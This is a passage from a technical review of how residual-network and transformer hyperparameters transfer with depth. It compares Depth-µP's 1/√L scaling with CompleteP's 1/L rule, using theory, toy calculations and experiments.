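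Yang and colleagues argue that a network wastes parameters when its neighbouring layers are nearly the same. When α is above 1/2, the random weights of the hidden layers stop influencing training as depth grows, so the only remaining randomness comes from the input and output layers. Yang and colleagues compare the extreme case, α = 1, to a wide network in which all neurons have become essentially the same, although they note that the layers still differ somewhat.

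"Tensor Programs VI" calls µP with α = γ = 1/2 Depth-µP, and claims that it is the only parametrization in the family studied that satisfies the stability conditions, learns features and reaches κ = 1/2. The claim covers blocks of the form φ(Wh), where W is a single weight matrix and φ is a nonlinear function.

#### How the nonlinear function affects diversity

The function φ determines how similar the updates to neighbouring blocks are. The gradient with respect to Wh is the gradient flowing along the skip connection, multiplied coordinate by coordinate by the slope of φ. In a linear network the slope is always 1, so neighbouring blocks receive almost identical gradients. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 0 or 1 depending on the sign of the coordinate. Under Depth-µP, that sign depends mostly on the block's own random weights, so two neighbouring blocks zero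 out different coordinates of the gradient, and the cosine similarity of their gradients is about 0.5. The absolute value function has a slope of −1 or 1, so the similarity is about 0. Yang and colleagues found that deep networks trained much better with the absolute value function than with ReLU.

This benefit has a side effect called linearisation. The learned part of Wh is only about 1/√L as large as the random part, so the sign of each coordinate depends on the random weights, and each block responds almost linearly to its own weight updates. The same holds for any α from 1/2 up to but not including 1. At α = 1, the two parts are the same size, so blocks respond nonlinearly, but the random signs no longer make the gradients of neighbouring blocks so different. Yang and colleagues consider linearisation harmless in blocks with one weight matrix, because the input to each block still carries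 everything that earlier blocks have learned. They reach a different conclusion for blocks with two or more matrices, such as those in transformers.

ReLU causes another problem at initialisation because its outputs are never negative and so do not cancel. If the coordinates of Wh are standard normal, the average output is about 0.4. With a multiplier of 1/√L, 1,024 blocks add at least 0.4 × 1,024/32, or about 13, to the average coordinate, whereas independent outputs with mean zero would typically add about 1. Yang and colleagues fix this by subtracting the average over coordinates from each block's output. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved that without such a correction the vector can diverge with depth even at 1/√L. They avoided this by applying the nonlinear function before the weights, in blocks of the form Wφ(h), because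 the random weights then give the outputs a mean of zero. They note that transformers commonly use this ordering.

For networks of this kind, Yao and colleagues made the infinite-depth argument rigorous, under some technical assumptions and with one training example per SGD step. The proof is difficult because backpropagation uses the same weight matrices as the forward pass, so the gradients become correlated with the vectors in a way that doesn't disappear as width grows. Under Depth-µP, this effect is of order 1/L² in each layer, compared with 1/L for the learned change, so the sum of the effect over all layers shrinks as 1/L. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, the gap from the predicted limit shrank with depth and width at about the expected rate.

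#### Other criteria

Feature diversity is one criterion for choosing among the surviving values of α, and other criteria give other answers. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) finds that 1/L scaling lets training change the features inside each block as much as possible. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) shows that 1/L is enough to keep bounds on the slope and curvature of the loss independent of depth, without assuming anything about initialisation or correlations between layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives 1/√L for blocks with one weight matrix and 1/L for blocks with two or more.

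### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested Depth-µP on networks of width 256 whose blocks each had one weight matrix, a ReLU and mean subtraction. They trained networks of 8 to 1,024 blocks on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 50 epochs, using five random seeds. At depth 8, they tuned the learning rate and the constant in front of the residual multiplier, then scaled both according to each rule for the deeper networks. They held the input and output layers fixed, so the results concern only the hidden layers.

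The table shows how the best learning rate behaved, with each rule's depth scaling factored out. The row with α = 0 and γ = 1 comes from the conference version of the paper.

| α | γ | Best learning rate as depth grows | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Small shift at first, about 0.001 from depth 64 | Improves steadily with depth |
| 1/2 | 0 | Shifts significantly | Not the focus of the comparison |
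| 0 | 1 | Shifts significantly | Gets worse at large depths |
| 0 | 0 | Shifts even more | Gets worse at very large depths, even at the best rate |
| 1 | 0 | Shifts significantly, apparently upwards | Higher than under Depth-µP |

The second row fits the theory closely. With α = 1/2 and an unscaled Adam learning rate, the sum of the learned changes grows as √L, so the best rate should fall by a factor of about 11 between depths 8 and 1,024. Depth-µP builds in this reduction. The best value of the constant in front of the residual multiplier also stabilised as depth grew. The learning rate still transferred when the researchers switched to the absolute value function and normalised each block's input, which makes the network more like a transformer.

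The last row matters most for the dispute over depth, because α = 1 passes every stability condition and learns features. Yang and colleagues take the shift in the best learning rate as evidence that transfer requires feature diversity as well as feature learning. But the shift could also come from slow convergence. At α = 1, the sum of the initial block outputs falls as 1/√L, so it is about 11 times smaller at depth 1,024 than at depth 8. The shallow network used for tuning therefore starts from a quite different state than its deep target, and the best learning rate may still be moving towards a limit that it would reach at a greater depth or from a deeper proxy. The experiment can't distinguish this from a lack of diversity.

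Direct measurements of diversity partly supported the theory. After 1,000 training steps, the difference between layers under Depth-µP grew roughly as √ε at every depth. At α = 1, it moved from √ε towards ε as the networks got deeper, as predicted. But under Depth-µP the exponent also rose gradually with depth and training time, so diversity declined somewhat. The researchers attribute the change over time to growing correlations between layers, but have no clear explanation for the change with depth.

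Even when the best learning rate stayed the same across depths, deeper networks did not always reach a lower loss. When Yang and colleagues put the ReLU before the weights, Depth-µP still transferred the learning rate, but the loss was much worse and stopped improving beyond 8 blocks, even at the best settings for each depth. They attribute this to low gradient diversity. Yao and colleagues used the same ordering and found that both training and test loss improved with depth under Depth-µP. They trained with SGD at width 128, while Yang and colleagues used Adam at width 256, and it is unclear whether that accounts for the difference.

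The deepest networks in these experiments had four times as many blocks as coordinates in each vector, well outside the regime that the theory describes. Hyperparameters still transferred, which suggests that the √L rule for one-matrix blocks applies more broadly than its derivation shows. The evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from small fully connected networks trained on one set of small images, and Yang and colleagues judged transfer by training loss alone.

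## The view that no known scaling gives depth transfer in transformers

The theory behind Depth-µP covers residual blocks with a single weight matrix, but transformer blocks contain more. An MLP block applies two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. An attention block passes each vector through a value matrix and then an output matrix, and two further matrices determine which positions are read. In the paper that introduced Depth-µP, Yang and colleagues argued that division by √L stops working for such blocks and that no other scaling of the learning rate and the residual multiplier can replace it, citing "fundamental limitations in all possible infinite-depth limits". They supported this with a calculation, experiments on small image classifiers and a test on a transformer.

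### One update to a block with two matrices

The smallest example has a single number h in place of the vector and two weights in each block:

new h = h + L^-α · W₂W₁h

Both weights start at about size 1. If training changes them by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the block's output changes by

L^-α · (W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁) · h

The terms W₂Δ₁ and Δ₂W₁ each contain one weight change, and Δ₂Δ₁ contains two. As in one-matrix blocks, the weight changes must have size L^(α−1) for each block to contribute a learned change of about 1/L. The term with both changes then has size L^-α · L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). It is smaller than each of the other two terms, and its ratio to each is L^(α−1). The table gives this ratio at several depths.

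| α | L = 4 | L = 64 | L = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 3/4 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, suppose that α = 1/2, that h and both weights equal 1, and that each weight grows by 1/√L. At L = 4, both weights become 1.5 and their product increases by 1.25, from 1 to 2.25. The interaction between the two changes accounts for 0.25 of this increase, or 20%. At L = 1,024, the weights become 1.031 and the product 1.063, and the interaction accounts for only 1.5% of the increase. After the multiplier is applied, the changes summed over all blocks are similar at the two depths, about 2.5 and 2.0 if h stays near 1. The deep network therefore learns about as much as the shallow one, but almost entirely through terms in which only one weight has changed.

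Dey and colleagues gave the argument in this one-number form, and Yang and colleagues gave it with matrices. The calculation extends to blocks with more layers, where a term with j changed matrices is L^((j−1)(α−1)) times the size of a term with one. At α = 1/2 and L = 1,024, a term with three changed matrices is about a thousandth of the size of a term with one. When Dey and colleagues simulated the two-weight block, its response approached linearity at a rate of 1/√L for α = 1/2 and remained nonlinear for α = 1.

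### Matrices that learn separately

In a block with two matrices, W₁ produces intermediate features and W₂ turns them into the block's output. The term Δ₂W₁ represents W₂ learning to use the random features W₁ produced before training. W₂Δ₁ represents W₁ learning new features that reach the output only through the random initial W₂. Only Δ₂Δ₁ represents W₂ learning to use the features W₁ has learned. Under the 1/√L rule, this term becomes negligible in a very deep network.

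The network as a whole still learns features, because each block acts on a vector that earlier blocks have changed, so a change in the fifth block interacts with a change in the ninth. But Yang and colleagues concluded that each block on its own behaves like a network in the kernel regime, where the output is linear in the weight changes. In the limit of infinite depth, replacing every block with its linear approximation around the initial weights would give the same performance.

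Blocks with one matrix have no such interaction, since the change in Wh is just Δh. Yang and colleagues consider linearisation harmless in these blocks, but they think it is why hyperparameters do not transfer in two-matrix blocks. The best learning rate for a shallow network depends partly on how changes within a block multiply, but in a deep network those changes only add.

*The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* gives a rigorous version of the linearisation result for a broad class of blocks, using a multiplier of c/L, where c grows with depth but more slowly than √L. If the size of each block stays fixed, then after a fixed number of gradient descent steps the gap between the network and its limit with linearised blocks shrinks at least as fast as 1/c + 1/L + c/√L. The proof covers multipliers between 1/L and 1/√L but not 1/√L itself, where the last term no longer shrinks.

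### Experiments with two-matrix blocks

Yang and colleagues first compared networks with one and two matrices per block on CIFAR-10, matching the total number of matrices. With ReLU and no normalisation, the two-matrix networks had a higher loss after 11,000 steps but caught up by 38,000. With the absolute value function and normalisation, they were still well behind at 38,000 steps. In both designs, the best learning rate also shifted as the number of blocks grew.

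The difference in loss is weak evidence for linearisation, because a two-matrix network has half as many skip connections as a one-matrix network with the same number of matrices, and this could affect training for other reasons. The shift in the best learning rate bears more directly on transfer, and a second experiment shows a pattern the linearisation argument predicts.

#### The slope of the good settings

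In the second experiment, the researchers varied the learning rate and the constant a in front of the residual multiplier together, for networks of 2 to 1,024 blocks. They used the absolute value function, normalisation and Adam, and trained for 50 epochs. They plotted the loss at each depth as a heatmap, with the two settings on logarithmic axes. The good settings formed a diagonal ridge, along which a higher learning rate compensated for a lower multiplier.

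With 2 blocks, the ridge had a slope of about −2, so doubling the learning rate and dividing the multiplier by 4 gave similar performance. With 1,024 blocks, the slope was about −1, so halving the multiplier was enough to keep performance similar when the learning rate doubled. Slopes at intermediate depths fell in between, and ReLU networks showed the same change, with or without normalisation.

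The toy block reproduces this pattern. Let r be the change in each weight relative to its initial size, and assume that r is proportional to the learning rate. The learned change in the block's output is then proportional to a(2r + r²). Settings that keep it constant lie on a curve with a slope of

−(2 + 2r) / (2 + r)

The slope approaches −2 as r grows, because the interaction r² dominates, and −1 as r approaches 0. If r is 10 after training in a network with 2 blocks, the slope is −1.83. With 1,024 blocks, the 1/√L rule makes r about 23 times smaller, or 0.44, and the slope is −1.18.

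A scaling rule multiplies all learning rates by one factor and all multipliers by another. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the heatmap without changing the slope of the ridge. For this reason, Yang and colleagues concluded that no rule with one learning rate per block can transfer the settings robustly.

For example, suppose that three pairs of learning rate and multiplier, (η, a), (2η, a/4) and (4η, a/16), do equally well in the 2-block network. Suppose also that a scaling rule carries the first pair to a good setting for the 1,024-block network. The same rule then gives the third pair a multiplier four times too low, because the deep network needs a/4 at that learning rate. Transfer therefore succeeds or fails depending on which pair the engineer chose, and the engineer has no reason to prefer one over another because all three do equally well in the shallow network.

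This argument concerns the whole set of good settings. The slope alone doesn't rule out transfer of the optimum, because a rule could still map the shallow network's best pair to the deep network's. But with the 1/√L scaling factored out, the best pair also shifted towards a lower learning rate and a higher multiplier as depth increased from 32 to 1,024 blocks.

That movement does not favour the 1/L rule either. Under that rule, the best learning rate on these axes would have risen by a factor of about 5.7 between 32 and 1,024 blocks and the best multiplier would have fallen by the same factor, but the reported shift is in the opposite direction. These heatmaps, too, come from small fully connected networks, so they may not describe transformers.

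### Why changing the scaling does not help

The heatmaps don't show whether separate learning rates for W₁ and W₂ could solve the problem, so Yang and colleagues considered the two learning rates and the multiplier in each block. They kept the initial weights at a fixed size because, with functions such as ReLU, changing the initial scale is equivalent to changing these other settings.

To avoid linearisation, training has to change at least one of the matrices by an amount comparable to its initial size. Yang and colleagues showed the effect of this change by splitting each block's output into noise, which comes from the block's own random weights and is independent of the other blocks, and drift, which is consistent across blocks.

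A large change in W₂ adds drift directly, because the gradient that produces it is similar in neighbouring blocks. A large change in W₁ also adds drift, even though its effect passes through the random matrix W₂, because the gradient that updates W₁ has already passed backwards through W₂. For a linear block with input h and gradient g, an SGD step with learning rate η changes W₁ by a multiple of −η(W₂ᵀg)hᵀ, so the change in the block's output is proportional to W₂W₂ᵀg. On average, W₂W₂ᵀ acts like a multiple of the identity matrix, so the output change points largely along g, which is similar in neighbouring blocks.

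Once a matrix has changed by an amount comparable to its initial size, the drift in each block is therefore about as large as the noise. Across L blocks, noise adds up to about √L · L^-α and drift to about L · L^-α. The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates for the options at L = 1,024, assuming both matrices change by the same relative amount.

| Multiplier | Relative weight change | Noise, summed | One-matrix changes, summed | Two-matrix changes, summed | Objection |
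|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√L | 1/√L | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | Blocks become linear |
| 1/√L | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 | Training is unstable |
| L^(-3/4) | L^(-1/4) | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | Blocks become linear, and feature diversity is lost |
| 1/L | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 | Feature diversity is lost |

The last row is stable and keeps the interaction between the two matrices, and Yang and colleagues reject it only because it lacks feature diversity.

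The conflict between noise and interaction does not depend on the choice of learning rates, as a short calculation in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* makes clear. Let m be the multiplier, and let w₁, w₂, d₁ and d₂ be the sizes of the two initial matrices and their changes, measured by how much each matrix stretches a typical vector. For every kind of learned change to add up to order 1, the products m·w₂·d₁, m·d₂·w₁ and m·d₂·d₁ must all be about 1/L. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

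m · w₂ · w₁ ≈ 1/L

The left-hand side is the size of the block's initial random output, so a block with full interaction must start with an output of about 1/L. Under the 1/√L rule, the output must be √L times larger to preserve feature diversity. No choice of initial scales or learning rates satisfies both requirements.

So the case against every scaling assumes that transfer requires feature diversity. Instability alone rules out a scaling, but low diversity does so only under that assumption. The direct evidence for the assumption is that the best learning rate shifts at α = 1 in one-matrix blocks, but slow convergence could also explain this shift.

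### Missing hyperparameters

Yang and colleagues left open the possibility that some scaling gives depth transfer. They suggested that the analysis leaves out hyperparameters that start to matter once blocks have more than one layer. They compared this to scaling width with a single learning rate for all layers, which they think prevents hyperparameters from transferring. µP solved that problem with separate learning rates, and a block with two matrices may likewise need a setting that nobody has yet identified.

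They did not propose candidates and left the search to future work. The suggestion is hard to test, since failing to find the missing setting would not show that none exists. The calculation above already allows any multiplier, initial scales and learning rates, so a new setting would have to change something else, such as the correlation between the initial weights of different blocks. Yang and colleagues note in another context that correlated weights can increase feature diversity beyond what Depth-µP achieves, but they do not connect this to the problem of two-matrix blocks.

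### The Megatron transformer

To test whether the problem appears in language models, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with 8 to 128 layers. Each layer contained one attention block and one MLP block. The team used Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large language models, and data from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Each run lasted 3,900 steps, with 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The learning rate rose for 500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

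The best learning rate depended on when the researchers measured the loss. About a third of the way through training, it was roughly the same at every depth. Near the end, it was proportional to 1/√L, so the best rate for 128 layers was about a quarter of the best rate for 8 layers. The highest usable learning rate followed 1/√L more closely at both times.

With Adam, a constant learning rate matches the 1/L rule and a rate proportional to 1/√L matches Depth-µP, so the transformer appeared to follow one rule in the middle of training and the other at the end.

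The multiplier barely mattered, so it did little to distinguish the rules. At depths from 8 to 128, changing the constant a over a 32-fold range made little difference to the loss halfway through training. In effect, the learning rate was the only setting the engineer had to get right. This also limits what we can infer about transformers from the CIFAR-10 heatmaps. If the multiplier has little effect, the good settings form a band almost parallel to the multiplier axis, and the change in slope from −2 to −1 has no obvious counterpart in transformers.

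Deeper transformers also had a slightly higher loss early in training and a lower loss by the end. The early comparison covers steps 128 to 256, while the learning rate was still rising, and the differences are at most a few percent of the loss.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the 1/√L rule might be useful for training transformers but was "likely to be brittle" to changes in the architecture, the algorithm or the length of training. They recommended measuring how the best learning rate changes with depth and extrapolating the trend, as developers of large models already did. This takes more compute than tuning one small proxy because it requires sweeps at several depths, but it does not depend on a disputed theory.

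The concern about training length is reasonable but goes beyond what the experiment tested. The learning rate is still high a third of the way through a 3,900-step run, while a 1,300-step run would have finished decaying it, so the loss measured at that point is not equivalent to the shorter run's final loss. Engineers usually tune for final loss, and by that measure the 1/√L rule transferred. The experiment also covered only one width, dataset and schedule, and Yang and colleagues did not report a comparison of complete 1/√L and 1/L parametrizations in the transformer.

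The version of the paper published at ICLR 2024 places less weight on the negative result. Yang and colleagues moved the analysis of two-matrix blocks and the Megatron experiment to the appendices. In the main text, they wrote that applying Depth-µP to transformers "should in-principle yield favorable outcomes" and left this to future work. In the appendix, they still describe blocks with two or more layers as defective.

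### The steps that later researchers dispute

Most later work accepts the ratio L^(α−1) and the linearisation of blocks at α = 1/2. Dey and colleagues use the same calculation to argue for α = 1, the only value in the stable range at which the ratio does not shrink. They reject the claim that lost feature diversity rules out α = 1, calling it a heuristic. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* reaches the same conclusion for blocks with two or more matrices. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) also cites the interaction between matrices in a block as a reason to divide by the number of distinct blocks.

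Mlodozeniec and colleagues dispute an earlier step in the argument, the inference that transfer fails because blocks are linearised. They report that the best learning rate transfers at both α = 1/2 and α = 1, which would mean that a block can lose the interaction between its matrices without losing transfer. They still think feature diversity may help language models.

*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* objects more generally that earlier analyses of depth transfer are heuristic, justify their rules only for toy blocks, and depend on infinite-depth limits, a particular initialisation and criteria based on feature learning. This objection applies both to the argument that no scaling works and to the arguments for 1/L based on the two-weight block.

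## The view that dividing each block by the depth restores transfer

Yang and colleagues rejected the 1/L rule only because it makes neighbouring layers too similar. In 2025 Dey and colleagues tested it on transformers and reported that the best settings for a 2-layer model were also the best for a 128-layer one. Their version, CompleteP, combines the width rules of the maximal update parametrization (µP) with a residual multiplier of 1/L (α = 1), and it covers parts of a transformer that earlier depth theory had left out. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan had already argued in 2024 that α = 1 lets very deep transformers learn better, and two of them worked on CompleteP.

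### Three requirements

Dey and colleagues derive the rule from three requirements. The first is that in an untrained network, the coordinates of the vector h should stay of order 1 at every layer, however wide or deep the network is. If each block applies ReLU and then a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, the squared length of h grows by a factor of 1 + L^(-2α)/2 per block. As L increases, the total growth factor over L blocks approaches 1.65 if α = 1/2 and 1 if α > 1/2, and it increases without bound if α < 1/2.

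The second requirement, a maximal update per block, is close to a condition Yang and colleagues had also imposed, that each block's learned change should be of order 1/L. Training the embedding layer and training the output layer should each cause a change of order 1.

Every α from 1/2 to 1 meets the first two requirements. The third, complete feature learning, requires that neither the network's output nor any layer be lazy with respect to any set of weights. A layer is lazy with respect to a set of weights if, as the network grows, its response to updating only those weights approaches that of a linear approximation around their initial values. The definition excludes weights to which a layer responds exactly linearly even in a small network. In a block with two matrices, the nonlinear part of the response scales as L^(α−1) relative to the linear part, so only α = 1 meets the third requirement.

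Yang and colleagues had already drawn this link to transfer when they explained why transfer fails at α = 1/2. The two groups disagree about whether a good rule must preserve feature diversity or the full interaction between matrices.

Dey and colleagues present complete feature learning as a heuristic and say they formulated it after seeing that α = 1 transferred, so their own sweeps can't count as a successful prediction of the theory. Later experiments by other groups are a better test.

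### The rules for a transformer

The rules compare each model with a base model, which had 2 layers in these experiments. The table shows how the settings change with r, the model's depth divided by the base model's depth, and gives the factors for a model 64 times as deep as the base.

| Setting | Rule | α = 1/2, r = 64 | α = 1, r = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual multiplier | r^-α | 1/8 | 1/64 |
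| Adam learning rate inside blocks (weights, biases, normalisation) | r^(α−1) | 1/8 | 1 |
| Adam learning rate of embedding, final normalisation and output layers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adam's ε inside blocks | r^-α | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Weight decay λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 1, no learning rate depends on depth, and only the multiplier and ε change.

Dey and colleagues found the rules for biases and normalisation layers after a test failed. They trained models of increasing depth for ten steps and measured the size of h after the last block. At α = 1/2, under the rules from earlier papers, training became unstable as depth grew. Those papers had considered only the weight matrices, but a transformer can also have trainable biases, and its normalisation layers usually have trainable gains. Adam moves each bias by about η per step, so at α = 1/2 a block's bias adds about η/√L to each coordinate of h, and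 L blocks add about η√L. When the researchers also divided the learning rates of biases and normalisation layers by √L, training was stable at every depth. At α = 1, the biases add only about η in total, so this correction is unnecessary.

Weight decay needs no separate rule for depth. In the PyTorch form, one step of decay changes a layer's output by a fraction ηλ, while the gradient update changes it by an amount proportional to η·n. Any depth factor in η scales both changes equally, so λ only has to grow in proportion to the width n. Kosson and colleagues recommend the same scaling, under the name independent weight decay.

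Scaling Adam's ε with depth let a wider range of base values reach a competitive loss in a test at α = 1. The rule is unnecessary in practice when ε is very small, and the main experiments used 10^-16. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found errors in the published ε rules for the embedding and output layers, and in the released code. Dey and colleagues have corrected both.

### The sweep from 2 to 128 layers

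The main experiment used transformers of width 256 with 2 to 128 layers. Dey and colleagues trained each model for 1,144 steps on 300 million tokens of SlimPajama, a mixture of web text, academic prose and code, using AdamW without weight decay. They varied the learning rate in one set of runs and the initialisation scale in another. Because every model had the base width, µP was identical to the standard parametrization (SP).

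Under SP and µP, the best learning rate and the best initialisation scale both shifted with depth. They also shifted at α = 1/2, where the best base learning rate rose with depth. The rule for α = 1/2 divides Adam's actual learning rate by √L, so this rise means that the rule reduces it too much. At α = 1, the best values of both settings stayed nearly fixed. When every model used the best settings for the 2-layer model, only the models with α = 1 improved consistently as they got deeper.

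The best base rate at α = 1 was about 0.004. The training curves show that at the same rate with α = 1/2, deeper models took longer to overtake shallower ones. They did not finish with lower losses until the base rate was four times higher. The drift at α = 1/2 may therefore depend partly on how long training lasts.

The deepest models were trained on few tokens for their size. Counting embeddings, the 2-layer model has about 27 million parameters and the 128-layer model about 126 million, so 300 million tokens is 11 tokens per parameter for the first and 2.4 for the second. The researchers therefore repeated the learning rate sweep with 20 tokens per parameter at every depth, a tuned weight decay, and batch sizes that grew with the compute used. The loss was much less sensitive to the learning rate than before under every parametrization. With the 2-layer model's learning rate, α = 1 still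 gave the lowest losses.

The second sweep is closer to how developers train real models, but it is a weaker test of transfer because the loss is less sensitive to the learning rate, which makes errors in the learning rate harder to detect. The claim that only α = 1 transfers therefore rests mainly on the short runs. The theory also assumes a fixed number of tokens, and Dey and colleagues acknowledge that its success at a fixed number of tokens per parameter is an empirical finding.

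### Training without feature diversity

At α = 1, the sum of the blocks' random outputs shrinks as 1/√L, so a very deep untrained network passes its input on almost unchanged. In the ReLU example above, the blocks of an untrained 2-layer network increase the squared length of h by 27%, and those of a 128-layer network increase it by 0.4%. At α = 1/2, the increases are 56% and 65%.

Dey and colleagues accept that the random part vanishes, but their models trained better without it. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 million weights and 125 layers reached a validation loss of 2.497 at α = 1, compared with 2.534 at α = 1/2 and 2.537 under µP. With 24 layers and the same number of weights, the two values of α gave closer losses, 2.443 and 2.455. Larger models with α = 1 also needed less compute to reach a given loss.

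This shows that a transformer can train well with little feature diversity at the start, but not that diversity is useless. All the models in the comparison used a base learning rate tuned at 2 layers. In the sweep, such a rate was too low for deep models at α = 1/2, so a poor learning rate probably explains some of the gap. A direct test of the value of diversity would tune the learning rate separately for each parametrization at each depth.

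### A deep, narrow network behaves like a wide one

Yang and colleagues compared a network at α = 1 to a wide layer in which all neurons have become nearly identical. The mathematician Lénaïc Chizat offers a different picture in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, which proves results about how residual networks train as their depth grows.

In this analysis, each block has M units, which are neurons in an MLP block and attention heads in an attention block. M is the block's hidden width and is separate from n, the number of coordinates in h. Chizat proved that if the blocks start with independent random weights, then as L grows the network approaches the same limit as it would with infinite M, even if each block contains a single neuron (M = 1). Earlier proofs required M to grow as well, or relied on unusual initial weights that were correlated across layers.

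Depth can replace width because h changes smoothly from block to block, a property Yang and colleagues regard as redundancy. In a network with 1,000 blocks of one neuron each, for example, each block changes h by only about 1/1,000, so h is almost constant over any 50 neighbouring blocks. Those 50 neurons therefore receive nearly the same input and add their outputs together, much as they would in one layer. They have different random weights, so they are not copies of one another.

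For MLP blocks with two matrices, the theorem bounds the gap between a network's output and its limit. After a fixed number of gradient descent steps, the gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

1/L + √(n/(LM))

The first term is the error from replacing a smooth path with L separate steps. The second is a sampling error, because the limit averages over all possible units and the network contains only LM of them. The width n appears in the second term because a unit's random initial weights are about √n times larger than its learned changes.

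In a standard transformer, the MLP blocks have M = 4n, so the second term is 1/(2√L) at every width. The table shows both terms without the unknown constants.

| L | 1/L | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

Chizat checked the predicted rates on small networks with 10 training examples and vectors of length 10. After 100 steps, 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM) closely matched the measured gap, including at M = 1.

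The theorem also gives a more general form of the 1/L rule, stated in terms of the block's scale, which is its multiplier times the initial size of its output weights. If this scale is proportional to √n/(LM), training changes the features inside each block as much as possible without making the network unstable. This matches CompleteP's rule when M is proportional to n, but that rule needs a correction when M and n change by different factors.

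The existence of this limit doesn't guarantee transfer. The bound is large for a 2-layer proxy, so it can't explain why settings tuned at 2 layers worked at 128. It is also limited because its constants depend on the number of training steps, and large models train for many more steps than small ones. The proof keeps the embedding and output layers fixed and uses gradient descent, with clipped gradients for the two-matrix blocks. Chizat expects the method to extend to Adam under some conditions.

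### One matrix per block, or several

Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate shifted at α = 1 in networks whose blocks have one weight matrix, while Dey and colleagues found that it didn't shift in transformers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* offers a reason why this difference in architecture matters.

The calculation showed that a block with two matrices must start with an output of about 1/L for the interaction between their changes to survive at great depth. A block with one matrix has no such interaction, and its initial output only has to be about 1/√L or smaller. Both 1/√L and 1/L meet this condition, so choosing between them requires another criterion, such as feature diversity.

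The 1/L rule works for blocks with any fixed number of matrices, provided there are two or more. The size of each learned term is the block's initial output multiplied by the relative change in each matrix that the term involves. Suppose a block has three matrices, its initial output is 1/L, and each matrix changes by half its initial size. A term in which one matrix changes is then 0.5/L, and the term in which all three change is 0.125/L, so the ratio between them is the same at every depth.

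With most modern optimisers, including Adam and Muon, the recipe is µP's width rules plus a 1/L multiplier on each block, where L is the depth. SGD also needs a depth correction to its learning rate.

The researchers tested the rule on GPT-2-style language models with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256. Each learning rate run used 300 million tokens and no weight decay. They focused on newer optimisers: two versions of Muon, Shampoo (which, like Muon, rescales whole gradient matrices) and Sophia (which uses estimates of curvature). With the 1/L multiplier, the best base learning rate stayed nearly the same when they increased the width, the depth or both. With 1/√L and its matching learning rate, the best base rate shifted as depth grew.

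With one version of Muon, SP also transferred fairly well across depth, so the learning rate sweep for that optimiser shows little difference between the 1/L rule and no depth rule. The researchers suggest that normalisation layers hid SP's problem with depth at the depths they tested. When they removed those layers, training under SP became unstable and transfer failed, while the 1/L models remained stable at 256 layers. This supports their explanation, but developers do use normalisation layers in practice. With Shampoo and Sophia, the 1/L rule transferred much better than SP even with normalisation layers.

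The researchers also added a third linear layer to the end of every attention and MLP block. The learning rate still transferred under the 1/L rule, but under 1/√L the best rate clearly rose. This supports the prediction that blocks with two and three matrices need the same rule. The experiment doesn't test the predicted difference between one matrix and two, which would require a transformer with a single matrix per block. The evidence on single-matrix blocks comes from the small CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues.

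The derivation covers a linear network after one training step, and extending it to nonlinear networks and several steps requires more assumptions. The researchers also note that the best learning rate still shifts slightly under the 1/L rule, and that with Sophia, SP reached a lower loss than the 1/L rule when they tuned each model separately. The theory doesn't guarantee exact transfer in finite models or the lowest possible loss.

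### Curvature that does not grow with depth

The arguments so far depend on random initial weights or on limits at infinite size. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (October 2026) uses neither, and instead analyzes how sensitive the loss can be, in the worst case, to a change in the weights.

If the weights of one block change slightly, the resulting change in h passes through every later block. Each block can enlarge it by a factor of at most 1 + C·m, where m is the residual multiplier and C is a bound on how steeply a block's output responds to its input. These factors multiply, as they do when every block has the same weights, so the bound on the total enlargement grows without limit as the network deepens if m is 1/√L, but never exceeds e^C if m is 1/L.

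The researchers then bound the curvature of the loss, which involves pairs of blocks. Changing the same block twice contributes a term of order 1/L, and there are L such terms. Changing two different blocks contributes a term of order 1/L², and there are about L² of those. Each group adds up to order 1, so the curvature bound doesn't grow with depth.

Curvature in turn limits the learning rate. If g is the size of the gradient and λ is the bound on curvature, a step of size η lowers the loss by at least ηg − λη²/2. This guaranteed improvement is largest at η = g/λ. If λ and g are both the same at every depth, this step size is too, but the proof doesn't establish that g stays the same.

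This argument applies to blocks with any number of matrices and to several optimisers, as long as the weights stay bounded and the blocks' functions are smooth. Its weakness is that it considers only the worst case. It derives unlimited growth under 1/√L by assuming that every block enlarges the disturbance in the same direction, which blocks with independent random weights do not do. The argument therefore shows that the 1/L rule is sufficient for bounded curvature, but not that it is necessary. The researchers acknowledge that their bounds can't explain why 1/√L transfers in networks with one matrix per block.

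Their experiments resemble the sweep by Dey and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 models of width 256 and 2 to 128 layers on about 315 million tokens each, trying six learning rates between 0.001 and 0.04. With Muon, and with a related optimiser called MOGA, nearly the same rate was best at every depth. With AdamW, the deepest models were less stable and their best rate was about half that of the shallower ones. In image networks, MOGA also had a single best rate across 8, 16 and 32 residual blocks.

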